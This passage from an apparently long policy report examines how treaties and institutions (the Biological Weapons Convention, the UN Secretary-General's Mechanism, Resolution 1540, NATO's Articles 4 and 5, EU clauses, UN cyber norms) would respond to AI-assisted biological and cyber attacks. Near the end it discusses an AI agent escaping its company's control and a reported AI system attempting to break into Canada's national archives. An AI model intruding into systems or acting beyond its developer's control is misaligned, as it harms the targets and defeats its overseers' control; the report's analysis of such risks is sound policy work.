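The parties returned to the subject at their review conference in December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. The group has discussed verification, scientific advice, and help for victims, among other subjects. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), part of a long-running series by the observer Richard Guthrie, reports that at the end of August 2026, with five working days left, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text of the group's draft report. All of this agreement is provisional, because any state may withdraw it if the report as a whole fails.

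The draft would create two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and the other to help poorer countries with peaceful biology. For verification, it proposes another working group. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the specialist disarmament blog The Trench, explains that this group would develop measures to check compliance, some of which could be legally binding. Even if the parties adopt the whole draft, they will still have no inspectors, though they could negotiate about them in the working group.

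Governments disagree about what verification should mean. In September 2026 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, as Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO* reports. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" at the August session. Others would accept a mix of binding and voluntary measures, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). Russia's support for a strong protocol is hard to reconcile with its conduct in the talks. Russia and Iran are the two delegations that have recently objected to the draft, and in December 2025 Russia blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting, which ended after one day.

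Decisions require consensus, so a single delegation can stop the process. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that failure would send the parties back to where they were before that conference. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it produces a report, the chairman wants the 2027 review conference to put parts of it into effect immediately, because the next review conference is not due until 2032. A few delegates have asked whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol, where governments could discuss investigations of use without balancing them against help with peaceful biology.

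### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The UN can already investigate an alleged use of biological weapons by another route. During the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, the Secretary-General sent several teams to examine reports of chemical attacks. The General Assembly and the Security Council then endorsed a standing procedure, which diplomats call the Secretary-General's Mechanism. It works as follows:

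- Any UN member may report a possible use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons to the Secretary-General.
- The Secretary-General decides whether to investigate and does not need the Security Council's approval, so no permanent member can veto an inquiry.
- The UN assembles a team from a roster of several hundred experts, and sends samples to laboratories that governments have also nominated.
- The team visits the site if the government in control of it agrees, interviews patients and doctors, takes samples, and reports to the Secretary-General, who passes the findings to UN members.

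The Mechanism has never investigated an alleged biological attack. Its best-known mission, to Syria in 2013, investigated alleged chemical attacks. On 20 March the Syrian government asked for an inquiry into an attack the day before at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. France and the United Kingdom asked the UN to investigate other attacks, which they blamed on the government. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed a Swedish scientist, Åke Sellström, to lead the team, but it did not enter Syria until 18 August because of disputes over which sites it could visit.

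Three days later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a few kilometres from the team's hotel in Damascus. The inspectors reached the area on 26 August, after a sniper had fired on one of their vehicles. They measured the rockets, took blood and soil samples, and reported on 16 September that they had found clear and convincing evidence of sarin. Their instructions were to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, and they did not say who had.

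Most of the team came from the OPCW and some from WHO. A team investigating a suspected biological attack could also borrow doctors from WHO, but there is no biological equivalent of the OPCW to supply inspectors. The science would also be harder, because an outbreak usually has an innocent explanation and sarin in a rocket crater does not. Investigators would need to compare the germ with samples from the suspected laboratory, and the government that controls the laboratory could refuse to provide them.

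In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states called for a review of the Mechanism's rules. *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes their complaint that the core procedures have not changed since 1990. The complaint is reasonable, since genetic sequencing was at an early stage then. But a review would also give a chance to restrict the Secretary-General's freedom to act to governments that dislike it.

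### Attacks by private groups

These procedures are designed for attacks by states. Suppose a few people with no government behind them made the engineered virus in the WHO example. Article VI covers complaints that a party has broken the Convention, and private people are not parties. A victim state could accuse the country where the group worked of breaching its Article IV duty to prevent the attack. That government could reply that it has a law against biological weapons and that its police knew nothing. Article VII has the same limitation because it applies when a breach of the Convention has caused the danger, but the parties have agreed that they could send emergency help before the Council decides.

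The Secretary-General's Mechanism fits attacks by non-state groups somewhat better. The UN accepted Syria's first request for an investigation, which accused rebels. A country that was attacked would also have good reason to let the investigators in. They could confirm that the release was deliberate, but they could not search homes or make arrests, so police would have to find the attackers.

Police have handled the known cases. In 1993 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but it was a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill. Investigators learned what had happened only after the cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Japan had been a party to the Convention for more than a decade, but no government tried to use the treaty's procedures.

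The Security Council dealt with part of this problem in April 2004, after the exposure of a network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously under Chapter VII, binds every UN member, including those outside the Convention, such as Israel. States must not help private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid such groups to make, acquire or use these weapons, or to help anyone who tries. They must also secure related materials and control their export.

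Resolution 1540's definition of "related materials" includes technology that is covered by treaties or national control lists and could be used to design a weapon. A government could therefore extend its duties under the resolution to a specialised AI model for designing pathogens by adding the model to its national control list, but the resolution does not require this. A committee of Security Council members reads governments' reports and matches countries that need help with those that offer it, but it does not investigate attacks. The resolution therefore deals more with what a state should do before a private attack than with who should respond to one.

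Russia wants a separate, binding treaty on chemical and biological terrorism, which it first proposed in 2016. Its envoy to the OPCW has argued that the organisation could help draft one, while conceding that fighting terrorism is not the OPCW's job, according to 360.ru's *Россия призвала создать конвенцию против химического и биологического терроризма*.

### Trump's verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by creating "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists, because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Fluegel, who notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant", advised diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening even if the technical proposal was thin.

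Trump did not explain how the system would work. One plausible version would compare a state's declarations with scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and flag mismatches. This could help a small office screen more material than its staff could read. But it could not detect work that leaves no public record, and someone with access to the laboratory would still have to explain any suspicious pattern. Governments would also have to trust a model that one of them had probably built. The Convention currently gives nobody the right to follow up an alert with a visit.

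The United States submitted no paper on the idea to the working group's next session, in December 2025. Instead, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. According to The Trench, he suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual forms, spot troubling research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. On verification, he said only that AI might support measures at some later stage, and when he returned to the subject at the end of his remarks, he did not connect it to AI.

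The United States and Germany held another event on the subject in August 2026, beside the working group's session. The UN's disarmament office lists the event's topics as practical near-term uses of AI and further possibilities once models and data have improved (UNODA, 2026). These uses fall well short of what the president announced, but they could be valuable. Screening DNA orders, in particular, could stop a private attacker before any treaty procedure became relevant.

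### Amodei's proposed ban

A year to the day after Trump's speech, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke to the Security Council by video about the dangers of AI. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked governments to start with narrow agreements, the first being a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Zee News adds that the ban would also cover allowing others to use AI for that purpose. Amodei also proposed ways to check what models can do, common safety tests and a system for notifying countries of serious AI incidents.

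Existing law already covers much of what a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, or allowing such use, would prohibit. A state that used AI to develop a biological weapon would break Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every country to outlaw the same conduct by private groups. The ban on "allowing" such use would be new. Existing rules cover people who make weapons or help others make them, but probably do not cover a company that releases a model after careless testing, or a government that lets it do so. The new agreement could require both to take precautions, depending on how negotiators defined "allowing".

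Checking compliance would be at least as hard as it is for laboratories. Developers can look for dangerous requests when a model runs on their own servers, but once anyone can download the model and run it privately, no one else can see what they ask. A workable agreement would probably have to focus on what developers do before release, such as testing whether a model can guide a novice through the difficult steps, and let outsiders examine the results.

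James Lewis (2026), writing before the speech in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Center for European Policy Analysis), calls hopes for an international agreement on the subject "disconnected from reality". The Convention's record gives him considerable support, since its members have failed for more than three decades to agree on how to verify a ban they all accept. But the ban took only a few years to negotiate because governments left verification out. They could do the same for AI and add the checks later, though they might again fail to agree on them.

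In the American reply at the Council, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed any new global structure to constrain AI, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. He was objecting to AI regulation in general, not specifically to a ban on biological uses, so his position would leave room for a narrow agreement that creates no new agency.

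### Could any of these bodies question an AI developer?

Suppose police find the virus's designer and discover months of conversations with a commercial AI model. Other governments will want information that the AI company holds: what the model told the attacker, whether it had refused at first, and whether anyone else had asked the same questions.

No body under the Convention can demand them. An Article V meeting is between governments, so the company's home government would decide whether to answer and could include company staff in its delegation. The Implementation Support Unit can invite speakers but cannot summon them. In August 2026, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory voluntarily briefed delegates in Geneva on what their models can do in biology, at a 45-minute event that a research institute organised before the day's formal meeting.

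A team from the Secretary-General's Mechanism could ask a company for its records, but the rules do not require the company to reply. The company is also likely to be outside the country where the outbreak occurred, so consent from that country's government would not help. The 1540 committee deals with governments rather than companies.

Of these bodies, only the Security Council could go further. Its rules allow it to invite anyone whose information it considers useful, which is how Amodei came to speak. Under Chapter VII it could also order a state to obtain a company's records and hand them over, though the United States or China could veto an order aimed at its own developers. Prosecutors are better placed because they can ask the company's home country for evidence under legal assistance treaties. This process is slow but backed by courts, and the home country's police can usually obtain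 a warrant.

### The five tasks

Nobody has a duty to notify the Convention's staff of an attack. The annual forms include a section on unusual outbreaks, but they are too infrequent to give timely warning, and the staff would probably hear of an attack from WHO or the news. Amodei's proposed notification system would fill this gap for AI incidents if it covered what developers see, such as a user's persistent attempts to make a virus more contagious.

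No state has ever invoked Article VII, the Convention's promise of help, so the parties have had to practise on hypothetical cases. The United States paid for a workshop in May 2026 and an exercise in July to work out what a request should contain and who would respond. The working group has provisionally agreed on recommendations. In a real emergency, the doctors and laboratory staff would come mostly from WHO and friendly governments, whether or not the Security Council had ruled on a breach.

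The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism is the best instrument for investigating a biological attack. It can start an investigation without a vote and call on a roster of experts, and its findings in Syria have held up well. Its weaknesses are that it can be denied access to sites and that the biologists on its roster have never worked together on a real biological attack.

No standing body is responsible for attribution, or identifying who used a weapon, when the weapon is biological. For chemical weapons, the Security Council created a joint investigation with the OPCW in 2015. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and ended after Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The OPCW's members responded in 2018 by voting, over Russia's objections, to set up their own attribution team, which produced the finding on Douma. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could not easily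 do the same, because they work by consensus and have no organisation that could house such a team.

Only the Security Council can compel a response. Eleven days after the Ghouta report, it ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons without formally blaming anyone. It did so because the United States and Russia had already agreed on the plan. The Council could conceivably issue a similar order after an AI-assisted biological attack if the attackers were a private group that every permanent member wanted to stop. If the evidence pointed to a permanent member, or to a company that one of them wanted to protect, the Council would probably only hold a debate.

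## Cyberattack: NATO and collective defence

A state under armed attack does not have to wait for the UN Security Council to order a response, which any permanent member can veto. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of states to defend themselves, alone or with others. Under this right, the 32 European and North American members of NATO have agreed in advance to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. NATO leaders have held since 2014 that a cyberattack could be serious enough to count as an armed attack, though they have never treated one that way.

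In autumn 2026, attackers using AI tools hit the Canadian government, Britain's welfare department and the European Commission, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The Canadian breach involved a system that issues export permits for military goods, and it affected 4,600 people and organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says*. Neither Canada nor Britain has named an attacker, and both gave the investigation to their own agencies. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to push for international safeguards through the G20. A week before those disclosures, NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, called cyberattacks on the allies "relentless", according to News' *NATO chief warns of intensifying malign activities targeting alliance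 nations* (2026).

### Articles 4 and 5

Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty is easier to use than Article 5. Any member that believes its own or another ally's security is under threat can ask for consultations in the North Atlantic Council, where every ally has a seat. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025) lists nine such requests from 1949 to September 2025, none over a cyberattack. Consultation can lead to practical help. In 2012, after Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians, Turkey asked for talks and later for Patriot air-defence missiles, which the allies agreed to send.

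Article 5 contains the promise of collective defence. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025) explains that the treaty prescribes no procedure, but in practice it would work as follows:

- An ally suffers an armed attack, and asks for or consents to collective action. It may prefer to deal with the attack in some other way.
- The North Atlantic Council meets at once to discuss whether Article 5 covers the attack. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.
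- If the members agree, they may issue a statement that they are acting under Article 5.
- Each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force.

The last step lets each ally choose its response because the United States refused to promise more. When governments drafted the treaty in the late 1940s, the Europeans wanted a guarantee that American troops would defend them automatically. Under the looser wording, an ally could meet its obligation after a cyberattack by sending engineers or spare generators.

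It is less clear how far one reluctant member can obstruct the others. *NATO's Response to Aggression*, from the American policy institute CEPA, interprets the text to mean that all the allies vote on whether an armed attack has happened. According to NATO's own explanation, however, the allies can make that assessment individually or collectively, and the duty to help is an individual one. On that reading, a single government could stop NATO from making a joint declaration but could not stop the others from helping the victim.

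### How cyberattacks came under Article 5

The first serious test came in Estonia in 2007. The government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, which led to riots. On 27 April attackers began flooding Estonian websites with traffic, and over about three weeks they disrupted ministries, banks and newspapers. Estonia's defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, said at the time that NATO did not regard cyberattacks as clear military action, so Article 5 would not automatically apply. Many people blamed Russia, which denied involvement and turned down Estonia's request for legal assistance. An Estonian court convicted only one person, a local student, who paid a fine.

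Defence24's *Evolution of the cyber within NATO* calls the attacks the real turning point for the alliance, which adopted its first cyber defence policy in 2008. At the Wales summit in September 2014, NATO leaders declared cyber defence part of collective defence and said the Council would decide case by case whether a cyberattack justified invoking Article 5.

At the Brussels summit in June 2021, NATO leaders went further and recognised that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in some circumstances amount to an armed attack (quoted in Digital Watch, *Cyberattacks now can invoke Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty*). According to Wiedemar's *NATO Article 5 collective defense in cyberspace*, this followed a series of ransomware attacks on nearly every kind of critical infrastructure in the United States and other member states, in which criminals locked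 victims' files and demanded payment. Defense One (2021) welcomed the change as a shift from judging single attacks to judging whole campaigns.

Keeping every intrusion small therefore no longer rules out a response under Article 5. In practice, though, it is hard to add up small attacks because the allies would first have to show that one party was behind all of them. The law is also unsettled. In *Oil Platforms* (2003) and *Armed Activities* (2005), the International Court of Justice considered whether a series of minor attacks could together amount to an armed attack, but both times it found the evidence insufficient and did not decide the principle.

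The question will probably come up more often because of AI tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears as Andy Burnham Calls* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, but the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which favours the kind of campaign that the 2021 wording covers.

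### The "scale and effects" test

Lawyers usually judge whether a cyberattack is an armed attack by its "scale and effects". That phrase comes from *Nicaragua v. United States*, the 1986 case that also set the strict test of state control over private groups. The International Court of Justice held that sending armed bands across a border could be an armed attack if the operation was large and harmful enough that it would have been one had regular troops carried it out. A minor border incident would not qualify.

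The *Tallinn Manual* applied this reasoning to cyber operations. Independent legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, and a second edition appeared in 2017. It does not bind any government, but officials often consult it. Under the manual, a cyber operation counts as an armed attack if its consequences are comparable to those of a conventional one. The experts agreed that this includes operations that seriously injure or kill people or significantly damage property, but not spying, stealing data or briefly interrupting non-essential services.

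The Tallinn Manual records disagreement among its experts over whether a cyberattack that causes severe harm without physical damage, such as one that crashes a major stock exchange, counts as an armed attack. France's defence ministry said in 2019 that considerable economic damage could be enough. A government that wanted to invoke Article 5 over a purely financial attack would have to persuade 31 other members, some of which may hold a narrower view.

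Two power cuts in Ukraine help show where the threshold for an armed attack lies. In December 2015, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military intelligence officers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people for up to six hours. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Ukraine is not a member of NATO, so the allies never had to classify these attacks, but few governments would have called a short outage without casualties an armed attack. An outage of several days in midwinter would be different, because people would die from cold and failed medical equipment.

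The test does not depend on the weapon used. If AI agents shut down a power grid, lawyers would ask the same questions about deaths and damage as they would if human hackers or a bomb had done it.

### Why the threshold is undefined

NATO has deliberately never published the threshold at which a cyberattack would trigger Article 5. Jens Stoltenberg, then Secretary General, said in 2018 that it must remain "purposefully vague". A paper held by the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, gives the usual argument that uncertainty about the threshold may deter attacks that an adversary could otherwise safely keep just below it.

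Vagueness also suits the allies because they do not all agree on the law, and a published threshold would commit them to act whenever someone crossed it, even when a strong response would be unwise. La Voce di Venezia's *Il nodo Nato sull'articolo 5* reports that NATO's guidelines require any retaliation to be proportionate to the damage, and that this leaves the alliance's leaders free to judge how serious a particular attack is.

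There are good arguments against leaving the threshold unclear. A country under attack does not know whether its allies will support it, and it may not want to risk asking. An adversary may also underestimate the allies' resolve and cross a line it did not know about. That danger grows when an attacker lets AI agents choose their own targets, because it cannot be sure how much damage they will do.

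The record partly supports both sides. No ally has suffered a cyberattack that clearly met the scale-and-effects test, as one would expect if uncertainty about the threshold deterred the worst attacks, although adversaries may have had other reasons to hold back. That uncertainty has clearly not deterred smaller attacks. A published threshold might not have deterred them either, since most would fall below any that 32 governments could accept.

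Recent NATO summits have not clarified when a cyberattack would count as an armed attack. At The Hague in June 2025, leaders reaffirmed their "ironclad" commitment to collective defence, as Ukrinform's *NATO reaffirms Article 5 commitment* reports. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) repeats the commitment, mentions cyber assets and hybrid threats, and says that the allies are adopting powerful AI models. Both declarations are short, so the omission probably does not signal a retreat. Dublin City University's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* counts six clauses in the 2026 text, compared with nearly forty points in the 2024 text. NATO's website still says that significant cyberattacks may count as armed attacks.

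### Albania in 2022

Wiedemar notes that only one cyber campaign against a NATO member has led to a major public debate about Article 5. On 15 July 2022 attackers struck the Albanian government's networks and forced it to shut down its websites and online services, including the portal through which Albanians obtain most official documents. American investigators found that the intruders had first gained access about 14 months earlier. Albania, which shelters some 3,000 members of an exiled Iranian opposition group, concluded that Iran was responsible. Iran denied this.

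On 7 September Prime Minister Edi Rama cut diplomatic relations with Iran and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. A few days later another attack disrupted the computers Albania uses at its borders. Rama later said his government had considered invoking Article 5 and decided against it.

Albania received help without invoking Article 5. The FBI and Microsoft helped investigate the attack, and a US Cyber Command team spent months searching Albanian networks for intruders. On 8 September the North Atlantic Council declared its solidarity and acknowledged Albania's statement that Iran was responsible, but did not itself accuse Iran. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister the next day.

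Rama's decision not to invoke Article 5 was probably right. The attack destroyed data and embarrassed the government, but nobody died and most services came back, so it would have been hard to call an armed attack. A request that failed to win consensus would have shown other attackers how much they could do to a small ally. The case also shows that a victim can get technical help, intelligence and sanctions against its attacker without Article 5. Invoking it would have added a legal basis for force, which Albania did not want to use.

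### September 2001 and attacks by private groups

The allies have invoked Article 5 once, after Al Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. Al Qaeda is a terrorist organisation, so an armed attack under the treaty does not have to come from a state.

On the evening of 12 September the Council agreed that Article 5 would apply if the attack proved to have been "directed from abroad". On 2 October, after the United States had briefed it on the investigation, the Council confirmed that this condition had been met. Two days later the allies agreed on eight measures, including sharing more intelligence, opening their airspace and ports, and replacing American forces needed elsewhere. At Washington's request NATO sent seven radar aircraft to patrol the United States. The war in Afghanistan began as a separate operation under American command.

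Nearly 3,000 people died on 11 September, so no ally seriously disputed that the attack was grave enough to trigger Article 5. The condition that the attack came from abroad would matter more after a cyberattack. NATO says that events without an international element, such as purely domestic terrorism, do not qualify. Attackers can route their traffic through many countries, and Estonia found that an attack by a student in its own capital could look like the work of a foreign intelligence service.

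Lawyers still dispute whether states may use force in self-defence against a private group on another country's territory if that country did not direct the attack. Governments that accept this, including the United States, generally require that the host country be unwilling or unable to stop the group. Afghanistan's Taliban government, for example, was sheltering Al Qaeda's leaders and refused to hand them over. Few governments would treat a hacker in a country such as Brazil the same way, because the police there could arrest him.

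### What NATO can send

NATO's help against cyberattacks does not depend on Article 5. Since 2012, NATO has had small rapid reaction teams that can travel to an ally that asks for them. At the Vilnius summit in 2023, the allies added the Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability, through which national specialists help a victim remotely. According to the defence publisher Janes, they first practised using it within a larger exercise in 2025, in which 29 of the 32 allies took part. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's new methods, describes exercise scenarios that include attacks on critical national infrastructure and backup systems.

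In 2024 the allies also decided to set up an Integrated Cyber Defence Centre at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium. Its main job is to protect NATO's own networks and inform commanders about threats, including threats to the civilian systems on which armies rely. It does not provide emergency help to national power companies.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, considers the weak cyber capacity of smaller allies one of NATO's two greatest challenges in cyberspace. AI could widen the gap between large and small allies because the companies with the strongest models restrict access to their cyber features. A senior official quoted by For-UA, a Ukrainian news site, said in early December 2026 that NATO was setting up help so that allies without access to the most advanced models could protect their networks and fix weaknesses quickly.

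NATO is also buying such tools for itself. On 17 November OpenAI announced that it would give the alliance access to Daybreak, a cybersecurity platform that can review software and investigate suspicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. The next day officials and companies met at NATO headquarters to discuss how far military operations depend on civilian digital systems outside military control. The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026) quotes a NATO official who wants the allies to rehearse "surge support" realistically.

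NATO has no offensive cyber force of its own. If it needed to disrupt an attacker's computers, it would ask for volunteers among the allies that can do this, and they would keep command of their own operations.

### The European Union's alternative

Most European members of NATO also belong to the European Union, which has a mutual-assistance clause in Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union. If a member state is the victim of armed aggression on its territory, the others owe it "aid and assistance by all the means in their power". The wording is stronger than NATO's, which lets each ally choose what it thinks necessary. The EU clause also protects Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, which are outside NATO.

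France is the only country to have invoked the EU's mutual defence clause, on 17 November 2015, four days after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. The other governments pledged support at a meeting in Brussels, without a formal vote, and France then negotiated with each of them separately. Germany sent a frigate and reconnaissance aircraft to support operations against Islamic State. This procedure avoids a veto, which could help after a disputed cyberattack. However, the EU has no military command comparable to NATO's to organise the help, and the clause confirms that NATO remains the foundation of defence for countries that belong to both.

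Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers terrorist attacks and natural or man-made disasters, and no member state has ever invoked it. It does not require identifying an armed attacker, so it might suit a blackout of unknown origin better than either defence clause.

The EU is more active than NATO in punishing attacks that fall short of war. In July 2026 it accused a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, of sabotaging Polish infrastructure, including combined heat and power plants, according to the *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. It adopted its largest package of cyber sanctions the same day, according to the EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026). NATO's North Atlantic Council condemned Russia's activities and declared solidarity with the victims,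 according to HSToday's *NATO's North Atlantic Council Condems Russia's Malicious Cyber Activities*.

### A state disables a power grid

Suppose a hostile state gives a group of AI agents stolen passwords and tells them to shut down a NATO ally's electricity network in January. Half the country loses power for five days, and about 200 people die.

The grid operator and the national cyber agency would begin repairs. The government could request consultations under Article 4 on the first day, without having to prove who was responsible. Neighbours could send generators and electricity, and foreign specialists could work on the damaged control systems through NATO's virtual support capability.

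The deaths would almost certainly satisfy the scale-and-effects test. Identifying the attacker would take longer. Albania accused Iran 54 days after the first attack, and the EU's statement on the Polish plants came more than six months after a December 2025 attack on a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Governments would work faster after 200 deaths, so the three weeks the allies took in 2001 may be a better guide.

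AI would complicate the evidence. Dylan Browne, who heads NATO's communications agency, told reporters in December 2026 that it is hard to distinguish conclusively between attacks by people and those using AI agents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Investigators often recognise a hacking group by its habits, such as the way it writes code, but groups that use the same model may start to look alike. If the attackers rented a commercial model, the company's records might identify them, but a state that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would leave no such records.

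If the allies were nevertheless convinced, they could invoke Article 5, and each would choose its own contribution. The most likely responses are sanctions, expulsions of diplomats and cyber operations against the units responsible. Several allies would be reluctant to use armed force against a nuclear power over an attack that had already ended. International law would also restrict the use of force, since self-defence must be necessary to stop an attack or prevent further ones and cannot serve as punishment.

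The attacking state might claim that it only meant to spy and that the agents went too far. The *Tallinn Manual* reports a majority view that intention does not affect whether an operation is an armed attack, but also that a victim would have trouble showing that force was necessary if the damage was unintended. The attacker could help its case by shutting the agents down and paying compensation, and the allies would then have to judge whether it was telling the truth.

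### Criminals disable the same grid

Now suppose the attackers are a criminal gang that used a commercial AI model and demanded a ransom. The attack is just as grave, because the deaths and damage are the same, but the allies would find it much harder to decide whom to act against.

If the gang behind a cyberattack lives in the country it attacked, Article 5 does not apply and the police handle the case. If it lives in another country that cooperates, the attacked country can ask for arrests, and using force there would be neither necessary nor lawful. Only a gang protected by a hostile government would resemble Al Qaeda in 2001.

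That possibility is realistic. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (July 2026) says that Russia relies on criminals, self-described hacktivists and private companies as well as its intelligence services. The EU's statement says that some of these groups work under Russian instructions, direction or control. If the allies could prove that the gang did so, they could treat the attack as Russia's own. If Russia merely tolerated the gang, the allies would have a weaker claim, that Russia had failed to stop a known danger on its territory.

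The nearest real case is the attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. DarkSide, a ransomware gang probably based in Russia, broke into the company, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast, and the company shut its pipeline for several days. The United States did not invoke Article 5. The FBI recovered part of the ransom, and President Biden raised ransomware with President Putin the following month. Nobody died as a direct result, so the case does not show how the allies would respond to a blackout with 200 deaths, but it suggests they would start with the police.

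The company that supplied the model could do more than NATO in the first hours, because it could close the gang's accounts and search its own records for other targets. NATO could ask the company to do this but has no power to order it. If the company is American, American courts and agencies have that power.

### An agent that belongs to an ally's company

Collective defence is of almost no use against an intrusion by an AI agent that a company in an allied country has failed to control. This could easily happen, because most leading AI developers are American. In early October 2026, the research firm Transluce warned Canada of an apparent attempt by an AI system to break into the country's national library and archives, according to BetaKit.

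An intrusion like that would fall far short of the scale-and-effects threshold. Even if a runaway agent cut off an ally's electricity and people died, the victim would have no enemy to defend itself against. It would need the company to stop the agent and the company's home government to make sure it did. If that government was willing to act, force would be unnecessary and the legal argument for self-defence would fail.

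Deterrence fails as well, because it depends on a hostile government expecting that an attack would do it more harm than good under Article 5, and here no government decided to attack. Fines, lawsuits and regulation can make a company more careful, but NATO has no authority over any of these.

The North Atlantic Council would also be an awkward judge. The United States has a seat there and would have to agree to any joint statement criticising an American company. NATO itself would now be a customer of OpenAI, one of the companies that might be involved. This could help its staff reach OpenAI's engineers quickly in an emergency, but it could also make them slower to criticise the company in public.

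Browne believes humans are ultimately behind the use of AI agents in cyberattacks. This is a fair assumption about the attacks NATO was created to deal with, but it would mislead defenders in a loss-of-control incident.

Article 4 is the most useful part of the treaty in such a case. It requires only that an ally believes its security is under threat, so Canada could raise an American company's AI agent in the Council without alleging an attack. The allies also agreed in 1956 to try to settle disputes among themselves with NATO's help before turning to other international bodies, and the Secretary General can offer to mediate. Neither consultation under Article 4 nor the dispute procedure would oblige the United States to hand over a company's records, and a government that wanted them would probably have more success asking Washington directly.

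### The five tasks

Allies can notify NATO quickly, because each has a permanent delegation in Brussels and can ask for a meeting at any time. They also exchange technical information about attacks. But the treaty does not require members to report cyberattacks to NATO, and AI companies have no duty to report to it either. If the allies act under Article 5, they must immediately report the armed attack and their response to the UN Security Council.

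NATO has improved most at sending help, and an ally can receive specialists without first proving who attacked it. But there are few specialists, and in a campaign against many countries at once, which AI makes easier, each government would need its own experts at home.

NATO has little power to investigate. Its analysts can study malicious software and compare reports from different countries, but that evidence belongs to the victim, and police and prosecutors have to collect any other evidence. Attribution also remains a national decision. The North Atlantic Council can support an ally's accusation, as it did in cautious terms for Albania, which makes the accusation harder to dismiss as one government's opinion.

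NATO's members can compel a response from an outside state more forcefully than any UN agency can, and Russia and China cannot veto their decision to do so. They have this power only after an armed attack. Almost all cyberattacks are thefts, disruptions or small acts of sabotage, and for these the members have to rely on sanctions, prosecutions and the norms that states have accepted at the UN.

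## Cyberattack: UN norms, cybercrime treaties and technical response networks

For cyberattacks too small to trigger NATO's Article 5, governments rely on voluntary norms agreed at the United Nations, on police cooperation and on technical teams. These teams have helped one another across borders since about 1990, years before diplomats took up the subject.

### The eleven norms

In 2015 government experts from 20 countries, among them the United States, Russia and China, recommended eleven norms for how states should behave online. In short, under the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), states should:

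- cooperate to make information technology more secure and to prevent harmful practices;
- "consider all relevant information" after an incident, including its context and the difficulty of tracing it;
- not "knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" online;
- share information and help one another prosecute criminals and terrorists;
- respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
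- not carry out or knowingly support unlawful activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its services;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- "respond to appropriate requests for assistance" from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb such attacks coming from their own territory;
- keep supply chains trustworthy and try to stop malicious tools from spreading;
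- encourage people to report software weaknesses responsibly, and share the remedies;
- leave other states' emergency response teams alone, and not use their own teams for attacks.

In December 2015, the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by the report. That same month, a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine for the first time. The United States blames the attack on Russian military intelligence. Russia's expert had accepted the norm on critical infrastructure that June.

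The norms have been more useful for criticising attacks than for preventing them. When the White House condemned Iran's 2022 attack on Albania, it cited the norm on critical infrastructure. A victim can now accuse an attacker of breaking a standard that nearly every government has accepted, and its allies can repeat the accusation without first agreeing on the law.

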